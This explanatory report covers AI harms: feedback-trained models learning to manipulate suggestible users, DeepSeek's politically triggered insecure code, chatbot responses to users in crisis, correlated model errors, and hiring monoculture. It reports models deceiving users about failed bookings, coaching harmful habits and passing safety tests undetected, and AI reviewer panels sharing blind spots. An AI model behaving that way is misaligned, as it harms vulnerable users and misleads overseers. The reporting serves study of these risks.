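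*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training would produce this strategy. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. A second model generated thousands of users with names, jobs, problems and character traits. In the therapy setting, these users asked for help with habits such as gambling, smoking, theft or violence. Another copy of Llama simulated the user and scored each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on them, and repeated the process.

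When all the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the model began encouraging them within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist planned to take medicine from work and sell it to pay for lottery tickets. The model called the plan "clever" and advised her on how to avoid being noticed.

The researchers then made only some users suggestible, with descriptions implying that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The other users were independent and rewarded good advice. Even when just 2% of users were suggestible, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while behaving properly with nearly everybody else. This is targeted harm by this report's definitions, although no human chose the victims.

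In one variant, no user was described to the model as gullible. Half the users were suggestible, and the only clue was their favourite colour, which was red for suggestible users and blue for the rest. The model learned to exploit the red group even faster than it had learned to exploit users described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. The colour served as a proxy for suggestibility, as women's colleges did for gender in Amazon's résumé tool.

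In another variant, the two kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model had to work out which kind it was talking to during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with suggestible users and 20% of those with the others. Exploitation aimed at one group can therefore also affect people whom the model mistakes for members of that group.

Standard safety tests barely detected the change. The researchers used two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. The sycophancy tests measure, for example, whether a model changes a correct quiz answer when the user suggests a wrong one. When 2% of the users in training were suggestible, the model's scores matched the original model's.

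Two separate problems can hide this behaviour. The first is that harmless conversations dilute the harmful ones. If a model harms every suggestible user and nobody else, and those users account for 2% of conversations, an auditor who reads 100 random conversations should expect to find two harmful ones and has about a 13% chance of finding none. Reading more conversations solves this problem. The second is that the tests included nobody like the people the model had learned to exploit. Adding more quiz questions would not solve this, because none of them would involve a gullible gambler asking for permission to bet.

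The obvious remedies also worked poorly. The researchers mixed in ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's scores on the safety tests, so a developer might have concluded that the problem was solved. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. But in a booking task, where the model had previously learned to lie that failed bookings had succeeded, it instead learned to talk customers out of booking.

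No real people took part in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, and did not estimate how often it does. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but today's leading models are far more capable and their developers train them differently. Greater capability could make a model better both at recognising suggestible users and at understanding why it should not exploit them.

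Some evidence about rewards based on approval comes from real people. Wen and others, cited by Williams and colleagues, found that training on human feedback taught models to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right. But a model usually has no information about a paid evaluator, so it can only learn tricks that work on evaluators in general. A chatbot that remembers its users has much more information it could use to tailor its manipulation to each of them.

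In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a trial had liked it.

The GPT-4o episode supports the general worry about approval but not the specific claim about targeting, because the model flattered users of every kind. That is also why people noticed the flattery quickly. If the model had flattered only one user in fifty, far fewer people would have posted examples, and OpenAI might have taken them for isolated mistakes.

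### Worse work on certain subjects

A model can also respond to what a task is about. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that many programmers use to write code. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how the model responded when the security company added politically sensitive details to programming requests. The details, such as that the code was for a factory control system in Tibet, had nothing to do with how the program should work.

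Without details such as a mention of Tibet, 19% of DeepSeek's programs had security flaws, compared with 16% for a Western competitor, according to Cyber Daily. When the request mentioned Tibet, the share with severe flaws rose to about 27%. CrowdStrike also asked for an app for a Uyghur community centre, and the code left members' data open to outsiders. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that similar requests for a football fan club's website produced fewer severe problems.

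For some subjects, DeepSeek-R1 refused to write the code in nearly half of cases, often after it had planned the program. A refusal is less dangerous than flawed code, because the programmer knows about it and can use another model. Flawed code may look fine for years. The people at risk are the members whose names and passwords the community centre stores, and they may never have used DeepSeek.

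An average would hide this effect as well, since few requests mention Tibet. CrowdStrike found the pattern because it suspected political bias and knew which words to try. Its researchers say other models may react to words nobody has thought to test, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports.

It isn't clear whether this harm is targeted. It clearly would be if somebody had trained the model to sabotage Tibetan and Uyghur projects. But CrowdStrike suspects a side effect of the training that makes Chinese models comply with censorship rules. The model may have learned to associate certain subjects with something bad, and this may have affected the code it writes. The harm would then be systematic rather than targeted, like the gaps that arise when a hospital's algorithm predicts the wrong thing. Tests of the model's output can't easily separate the two explanations, because the code would be worse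 for the same groups in either case.

The result has other limits. CrowdStrike sells security products, and it tested a model that DeepSeek has since replaced. CrowdStrike also stresses that the sensitive words don't always produce insecure code. Most of the programs written for Tibet had no severe flaw, and a fifth of those written for no specified user were insecure. A programmer who checks all AI-written code for security flaws would catch many of the extra flaws linked to sensitive words.

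### Users in crisis

Some real users are vulnerable, like the simulated gamblers. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI (October 2025) estimated the share of users who show signs of a mental health emergency while using ChatGPT in a given week. The shares are tiny, but they amount to many people because ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Signs in a week's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people, out of 800 million |
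|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people probably belong in more than one row, so the numbers shouldn't be added together. The numbers also don't show that ChatGPT caused anybody's illness. People become psychotic or suicidal for many reasons, and many of ChatGPT's 800 million users would be ill whatever the chatbot did.

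The estimates are also uncertain because such rare cases are hard to count. Suppose 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 5,000 by mistake. A company that counted the flags would overestimate the number of cases about eightfold, while one that used a stricter detector might miss most of the real cases. City AM's *ChatGPT* quotes OpenAI's warning that psychosis and mania are hard to detect.

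Rarity also makes testing difficult. In a random sample of 1,000 users, there is about a 50% chance that nobody shows signs of psychosis or mania. So a developer has to write test conversations to find out how a model treats such people. OpenAI did this with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. After it updated the model, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92% in the psychosis tests and from 77% to 91% in the suicide tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

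OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its mental health tests around cases that had been difficult for its models, so the failure rates don't represent ordinary use. Multiplying the remaining 8% of bad answers by the 560,000 people who show signs of psychosis or mania each week gives about 45,000, but that isn't a reliable estimate of how many of them ChatGPT fails. The true number could be much lower, or it could be higher because someone in crisis may send hundreds of messages in a week and one bad reply may be enough to do harm.

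The improvement shows that the earlier model's poor answers were partly avoidable. That model gave an unacceptable answer in nearly three quarters of the difficult psychosis cases, and OpenAI lowered that share with an update, without building a new product. This kind of harm also accumulates, because a person with a delusion may return to the same chatbot every night, and each agreeable reply can make the next doubt easier to dismiss.

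Several US states claim that OpenAI's design choices caused such harm. The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued the company on 14 October 2026. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win people's trust, and that the chatbot then abused this trust. The states say it reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves, and helped people plan violent attacks. Florida filed the first such state lawsuit in June.

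No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It accepts that no system is perfect and says it will add more safeguards. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) includes a similar response.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states behind eight lawsuits had coordinated, shared lawyers and used long identical passages in their complaints. The suits therefore provide less evidence than eight separate investigations that reached the same conclusion would.

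Both the states' account and the experiment by Williams and colleagues describe a chatbot that pleases vulnerable people at their expense. But a chatbot that agrees with everyone would also do the most damage to people with delusions, without having learned to single them out. To find out whether a model treats vulnerable users differently, investigators would have to give it matching requests from vulnerable and other users and compare its replies. Complaints from people who were harmed can't settle this, because they don't show how ChatGPT answered everyone else.

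## Why separately built AI models make the same mistakes

Someone who gets bad advice from one company's chatbot can ask another company's, and a borrower refused by one lender can try another that uses different software. Trying a second system helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

Software engineers met the same problem with human programmers. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the computer follows the majority, in the hope that the teams' mistakes won't coincide. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that when Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986, the programs failed together significantly more often than independent programs would have. Programmers who have similar training or use the same reference books tend to misread a specification in the same way. Later work suggested that several versions could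 still be more reliable than one.

### What the models have in common

Developers pretrain a language model on an enormous amount of text, then use examples and feedback to teach it to follow instructions. Much of the text comes from the same public internet, so rival models learn from the same encyclopedias, arguments and errors. Many developers skip pretraining and start from a base model that another company has released, such as Meta's Llama. Companies also use similar designs and training methods, and they compete on the same benchmarks, so they have an incentive to fix the same weaknesses.

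Developers also use one model to write or grade training data for another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained strong models on weaker models' answers and found that the strong models improved more on tasks where they had differed more from the weaker ones. This suggests that the strong models picked up knowledge they lacked, and they can presumably pick up the weaker models' mistakes too.

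Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which is that when decision-makers' systems share components, such as training data or a base model, more people will be failed by all of those systems.

One experiment used US census records to test the effect of sharing training data. For the same people, one model predicted whether they had a job, another whether they had health insurance, and a third how their income compared with the poverty line. In one version, all three models learned from the same records. In the other, each learned from a separate random sample of the same population. A similar test used records of German borrowers. Sharing records usually made the models fail the same individuals more often, while average error rates stayed nearly the same. Comparing failures by racial group instead of by individual showed little of this overlap.

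The results for shared base models were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They expected models built on CLIP, a large image model, to fail on the same photographs more often than models trained from scratch, but the opposite happened. They suggest that the models trained from scratch learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs because they had seen no others, and that CLIP's much broader training may have prevented this. If so, shared data was again the cause, and a regulator relying on the original hypothesis would have worried about the CLIP-based models when the models trained from scratch shared more failures.

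Pretraining may also matter more than the later stages. When Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. This metaphor is useful for studying how models come to say the same thing, though it isn't a mistake. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, taught a base version of Llama to follow instructions using about a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the trained model wrote about a river 48% of the time. It adopted the sandwich comparison only after the researchers had repeated that example five to seven times. They conclude that instruction training mostly reveals and strengthens preferences that pretraining has already created.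 They tested only one small model, so larger ones may differ.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used results from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University.

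| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. They also rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions and had 20 models do the same. The models' differences from the human ratings were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies.

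Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predicted agreement. On Hugging Face, a shared developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and a shared base architecture by 7.6. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models, while a shared developer added only 2.2 points. When the researchers simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random to rank the same applicants, about a fifth of the applicants still got no interview.

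Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. More capable models get the straightforward questions right, so the mistakes they still make are on questions that mislead nearly everybody. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a legal question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option, often one that looked attractive.

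Some of the remaining "mistakes" are correct answers marked wrong because the test's official answer is wrong. Suppose 2% of a test's official answers are wrong and good models give the true answer to those questions. For a model that scores 60%, these correct answers make up 2 of every 40 marked wrong, or 5%. For a model that scores 95%, they make up 2 of every 5, or 40%. Any other model that knows the subject will be marked wrong on the same questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gives an example in which the official answer was B and all four models answered D. Part of the rise in shared errors among the best models may therefore come from flawed tests.

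### Forecasts, and whether people copy them

Forecasts avoid this problem because events supply the answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to give probabilities for 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Each model's error was its probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77, and excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and likens the three models to a single forecaster with random noise added.

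That conclusion is too strong, because the measure itself produces some of the correlation. If two forecasters both give 50% for every toss of a fair coin, each is off by 0.5 in the same direction every time. Their errors correlate perfectly, although neither has made a mistake. Real events also involve luck that no forecaster could foresee, which pushes everyone's errors the same way. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared flaw.

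Spiro also checked whether this bias had spread to people. For 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, he compared Metaculus users' combined forecasts from just before that month with those from the following February. The forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' predictions, but they had also moved towards the eventual outcomes. After adjusting for the shift towards the outcomes, he found no significant influence from the models.

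This is weak evidence that people resist the models' biases. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Spiro estimated. It also covered little more than the first two months after ChatGPT's release, and few forecasters can have relied on ChatGPT then. And Metaculus users were far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

The models probably learned their biases from what people had written. Before ChatGPT's launch, human forecasters overestimated probabilities on technology questions by 25 percentage points, almost exactly as much as the models later did. Across five subjects, the human and AI biases had a correlation of 0.87. The resemblance disappeared on questions settled after the launch, but that could easily be chance, since there were only five subjects and 60 later questions.

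### Choosing a baseline

All these studies compare the rate at which models agree with the rate expected if the models were independent. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that there is no neutral way to calculate the expected rate, and that the analyst's choice of method can make most of the apparent excess agreement disappear.

The simplest baseline uses only accuracy. If two independent models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they should both be right or both be wrong with probability:

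p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions. Two models each get 90% of the easy questions right and 30% of the hard ones. Within each kind, whether one model answers a question correctly is independent of whether the other does.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test | Baseline from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model is right | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
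| Both are right | 81% | 9% | 45% | 36% |
| Both are wrong | 1% | 49% | 25% | 16% |
| Both right or both wrong | 82% | 58% | 70% | 52% |

An analyst who knew only that each model scored 60% would expect them to agree on 52% of the questions but find that they agree on 70%. Researchers often report such an excess as a share of the largest excess possible. Here that share is (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.38. This excess comes entirely from mixing easy and hard questions, although it looks like a substantial link between the models.

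Tempting wrong answers have a similar effect. The 33% baseline for HELM assumes that a model that errs is equally likely to choose any of the three wrong options. If one option attracts 80% of errors and the others 10% each, two independent models will choose the same wrong option 66% of the time when both err (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), which is more than the 60% Kim and colleagues observed.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards using item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. It estimates the chance that a model gets a question right as:

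P(right) = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Treating each answer option as a separate item lets the method also account for tempting options. Adding difficulty to the baseline removed much of the excess correlation, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative.

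But this does not prove that the models are independent, because a question's difficulty was measured only by how many models got it wrong. If every model has learned the same falsehood, the question counts as hard, and its difficulty appears to explain the shared error. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing OpenAI's models on their own. These probably share designs and training data, yet the excess correlation between them became indistinguishable from noise. It reappeared when the researchers added other companies' models, some of which got the "hard" questions right. So shared errors are hardest to detect when every available model makes them. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any set of answers look independent.

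Jo and colleagues still see evidence of a real common influence behind shared errors. On Hugging Face, models fell into clusters that matched who had built them better than which subjects they were good at. The researchers could not settle the question for HELM, whose models may be too alike. They advise deciding in advance which kinds of agreement the baseline should explain, and reporting results under several reasonable baselines.

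Later studies with stricter baselines have usually still found some excess similarity between models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. Most pairs still shared more wrong answers than expected, but the baseline used each model's overall error rate, so differences in question difficulty could explain some of the excess. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-ended writing. Earlier researchers had exaggerated how alike the models were by comparing answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. A fairer comparison removed much of the effect, but not all.

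The right baseline depends on what someone wants to know. In the example with easy and hard questions, when the first model is wrong, the second is also wrong 62.5% of the time (25 out of 40), which is higher than its overall error rate of 40%. This matters to a user who asks a second model, whatever the cause, but a regulator deciding whether to make firms use different vendors needs to know the cause, because changing vendors won't make hard questions any easier.

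### Models that check one another

Companies increasingly use AI models to review other models' work, and often use several so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose 10,000 programs each contain a security flaw, and each of three reviewers misses 10% of the flaws. If the reviewers err independently, all three will miss about one flaw in a thousand (0.1³), or about 10 in total.

Now suppose that none of the models can recognise 5% of the flaws, and that each reviewer independently misses about 5.3% of the remaining flaws. Each still misses 10% overall, so testing the reviewers one at a time would show no difference.

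| Number of reviewers | Flaws all of them miss, if independent | Flaws all of them miss, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 526 |
| 3 | 10 | 501 |
| 10 | practically none | 500 |

With the blind spot, three reviewers miss 50 times as many flaws as the company expects, and hiring seven more barely helps. The correlation between any two reviewers' misses is about 0.47. A standard formula converts such a figure into an equivalent number of independent reviewers:

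effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Here n is the number of reviewers and r is the average correlation between their errors. Three reviewers with a correlation of 0.47 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, or about 2.1 at this correlation, however many reviewers a company adds.

Real panels perform about as badly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time. Difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed rather than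 by the models' own errors, explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. However, this measure can miss items that are clear to people but confusing to every AI model.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors seem no more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers to a question. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges based on small, older models had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Using models from different companies didn't help much, since leading models from different developers shared errors about as often as Google's Gemini models did with one another.

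Hossain and colleagues tried to rule out question difficulty as the explanation by adjusting for which questions the small models got wrong, and the correlation between the leading models' errors hardly changed. This is not strong evidence against difficulty, because the leading models' errors had almost no relation to the small models' errors, so the adjustment had little to remove. Mislabelled answers could also explain some of the overlap.

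A reviewer's accuracy matters as well as its independence. On the same questions, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11 leading and small models, even though the larger panel was equivalent to far more independent judges. Agreement can also be good evidence that an answer is right in subjects where models tend to make different mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were never unanimously wrong on 530 maths problems, and were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 difficult science questions, two of which turned out to be grading mistakes.

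A majority vote can also be less accurate than a single model. When the three leading models judged which of two answers was safer, they were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. On questions about Colombian law, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a user would not have known which one.

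*Scaling Sameness* (Gradient Institute, 2026) points out that when AI models review each other's work, a shared failure looks the same to a human supervisor as successful checking, because every reviewer approves. A reviewer may also favour work that resembles its own. Goel and colleagues had models grade other models' answers without seeing the correct ones, and every grader gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. A large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a more accurate Llama model as 67% correct. A company that relied on those marks would have chosen the less accurate model, which was also more likely to make the same mistakes as its reviewer.

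## Whether one shared algorithm shuts more people out

Hedden and Raghavan cite Kyle Behm, a job applicant whom Cathy O'Neil wrote about in 2016. One employer after another rejected him, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently scored him lower because of a mental health condition.

Creel and Hellman think the seriousness of such exclusion depends on how much of the market it covers and how important the opportunity is. They would like governments to break up dominant vendors but doubt this would be enough, because rival vendors often train on the same data. Developers of medical AI, for instance, have relied disproportionately on data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York.

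All this assumes that sharing an algorithm does shut more people out. Whether it does depends partly on what counts as being shut out.

### Measuring rejection by everyone

For k decision-makers, Bommasani and colleagues write their ratio for outcome homogenization as:

H = (share of people whom all k reject) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ is the share of people the first decision-maker rejects, f₂ the share the second rejects, and so on. A result of 0 means at least one decision-maker accepts each person, and a result above 1 means every decision-maker rejects the same people more often than they would if their decisions were independent. Without the division, strict decision-makers would always look worse than lenient ones, because by chance alone more people would be rejected by all of them.

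The ratio H can't be used to compare a market where most people fail with one where most succeed. Suppose five employers each interview 20 of the same 1,000 applicants, so each rejects 98%. If they choose independently, about 90.4% of applicants get no interview (0.98⁵). If they share an algorithm, 98% get none, and H is 0.98/0.904, or about 1.08. Although H is close to 1, sharing the algorithm cuts the number of people with at least one interview from about 96 to 20. The ten lenders' ratio was a billion largely because each refused only a tenth of applicants. Researchers should therefore report the number of people affected alongside H.

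Bommasani and colleagues also define a group version of H, which uses each group's rejection rates instead of each person's results. Suppose two employers each reject 60% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size. If their rejections were independent, 25% of all applicants would be rejected by both. The group version gives 26% (half of 0.36 plus half of 0.16), so H is 0.26/0.25, or 1.04. For the worse-off group alone, H is 0.36/0.25, or 1.44. Averaging over groups can therefore make a large disadvantage look small.

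### How a better ranking can make both employers worse off

A shared algorithm can also harm the employers who use it, even if it is more accurate than any method of their own. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* with a model of two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool.

Some candidates are worth more than others, and each candidate is worth the same to both firms. Each firm can rank the candidates itself, with some errors, or use a vendor's algorithm, which makes fewer errors. The firms make their own rankings independently, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in a random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

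Suppose three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to a firm. In the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In this example, each such mistake multiplies the probability by 0.5 for a firm's own ranking and by 0.46 for the algorithm's, so a firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm's does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

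| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But the firms average 123.6 when both use it, compared with 124.1 when neither does. When they rank candidates separately, the second firm can spot a good candidate the first overlooked. The best candidate gets no job 11.6% of the time if the firms rank separately, and 12.7% if they share the better ranking.

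This result needs two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better, on average, than the second candidate on the same list. A hiring committee with two posts to fill would then do better to rank the remaining candidates again than to hire its original runner-up. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. When both conditions hold, there is always some level of accuracy, higher than that of the firms' own rankings, at which both firms adopt the algorithm and are worse off as a result. If the algorithm is accurate enough, the loss disappears.

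The conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold with three candidates if the errors follow a normal distribution or a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme values more often. But Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case with 15 candidates and Laplace errors in which a firm does better by sharing its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. In Plackett-Luce, another common model, it makes no difference whether the rankings are independent.

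The losses are also small in the examples they calculate. The loss is about half a per cent in the table and about 4% in another example, and in an example with three firms the average falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, found a limit on the loss that holds for any number of firms and algorithms. When firms choose their sources of advice freely, the people they hire are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible choice of sources. This requires every source to be right more often than wrong about which of any two candidates is better, and no candidate to have a negative value. Losing half would still be a disaster for an employer, but only a market with a very contrived structure would come close to that.

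### Many employers and many applicants

Two firms are too few to show what happens to applicants across a whole market. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, model many firms with fewer places in total than applicants. Each firm estimates each applicant's value with some random error. Under monoculture all firms make the same error about a given applicant, while under polyculture each firm makes its own. The model sets applicants' preferences among firms at random.

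Peng and Garg then look for a stable matching, in which no applicant and firm would both rather have each other than what they have. In their model, every firm ends up with the same cutoff. Each firm makes an offer to everyone whose estimated value is above the cutoff, and applicants accept their favourite offer. Under monoculture, an applicant has one estimate, which clears the cutoff at every firm or at none. Under polyculture, an applicant has many estimates, and only the highest has to clear the cutoff. That gives everyone more chances, so the cutoff must be higher to keep the number of hires equal to the number of places.

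For example, take 25 firms with places for half the applicants. True values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and errors are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. The model then gives these chances:

| Applicant's true position | Any job, monoculture | Any job, polyculture | Favourite firm, monoculture | Favourite firm, polyculture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than 80% of applicants | 80% | nearly 100% | 80% | 34% |
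| Better than 60% | 60% | 98% | 60% | 14% |
| Better than 40% | 40% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Better than 20% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Firms do much better under polyculture, hiring almost nobody from the bottom half of applicants, although each firm's own estimates are as noisy as before. With enough firms, a strong applicant is almost certain to impress at least one, while even a weak applicant's best result is too low to get them hired.

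Under monoculture, everyone who gets a job gets it at their favourite firm, because an offer from one firm means an offer from all. But in this example, someone better than 80% of applicants has a one-in-five chance of getting no job. Under polyculture that person will almost certainly find work, though probably not at the firm they like most. They might still prefer monoculture if they are willing to risk having no job for a better chance at their favourite firm. Applicants in the bottom half do better under monoculture, because they need to be overrated to get a job.

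Monoculture also removes the advantage of applying to more places, since each applicant gets the same score everywhere. This could reduce inequality in college admissions, where application fees in the United States have reached $100. Peng and Garg cite figures showing that students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

Polyculture's advantage for firms depends on very large errors being rare. If they are common enough, an applicant's highest score mostly reflects luck. Hedden and Raghavan cite later work by Peng and Garg, which found that polyculture then approaches a lottery as the number of firms grows. Peng and Garg's model assumes that firms err independently under polyculture, but language models from different companies don't err independently. The model also doesn't cover racial or other biases that a shared algorithm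 could spread.

### The same number of jobs

Both sides of Peng and Garg's table leave half the applicants without a job. This is central to Hedden and Raghavan's defence of monoculture, although Raghavan had co-written the 2021 paper on its dangers. They argue that sharing an algorithm cannot leave more people jobless when the number of jobs is fixed. If two firms use the same ranking, the first hires the top applicant and the second can hire the runner-up, so a rejection by one firm needn't mean a rejection by the next.

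They illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each, in turn. Suppose nobody knows anything about the algorithms, so all six possible rankings are equally likely. If the firms share an algorithm, C is jobless only when ranked last, which happens in two of the six rankings: A, B, C and B, A, C.

If each firm has its own ranking, there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs. C can be left jobless in two ways:

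- The first firm hires A, which happens in two of its rankings, and the other firm prefers B to C, which happens in three. That makes 6 pairs.
- The first firm hires B and the other prefers A to C, which makes another 6.

So C is jobless in 12 cases out of 36, which is again a third.

A shared algorithm doesn't necessarily create unemployment, so outcome homogenization can rise while employment stays the same. In the example with five employers, sharing an algorithm cut the number of people with interviews from 96 to 20, but five people got jobs either way. The three-candidate example can't show whom real algorithms would exclude, because it treats every ranking as equally likely, which rules out bias.

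### Which groups lose out

Bommasani and colleagues fear that monoculture, in which firms share one algorithm, will reinforce social hierarchy. Hedden and Raghavan consider 100 candidates for 90 jobs at 90 firms. If the firms share an algorithm, a whole group is left jobless only if the algorithm ranks all its members in the bottom ten. Under polyculture, where each firm has its own algorithm, the same group is unlikely to be at the bottom of all 90 lists. This does not show that polyculture is far safer, because people can be left jobless without being at the bottom of any list. Someone whom all 90 algorithms rank second gets no job if each firm's algorithm ranks a different candidate first.

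They conclude that the risk to a group depends on how the available algorithms are biased. If every algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, but not always the same group, monoculture is certain to exclude one of them, while polyculture might not exclude any. If no algorithm is that biased, only polyculture could exclude a whole group.

Complete exclusion is an extreme test, though. Discrimination law compares selection rates, which can differ between groups even when no group is entirely jobless. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) found that groups can fare differently even when each college ranks applicants fairly, because applicants are less likely to end up without a place when colleges rank them differently.

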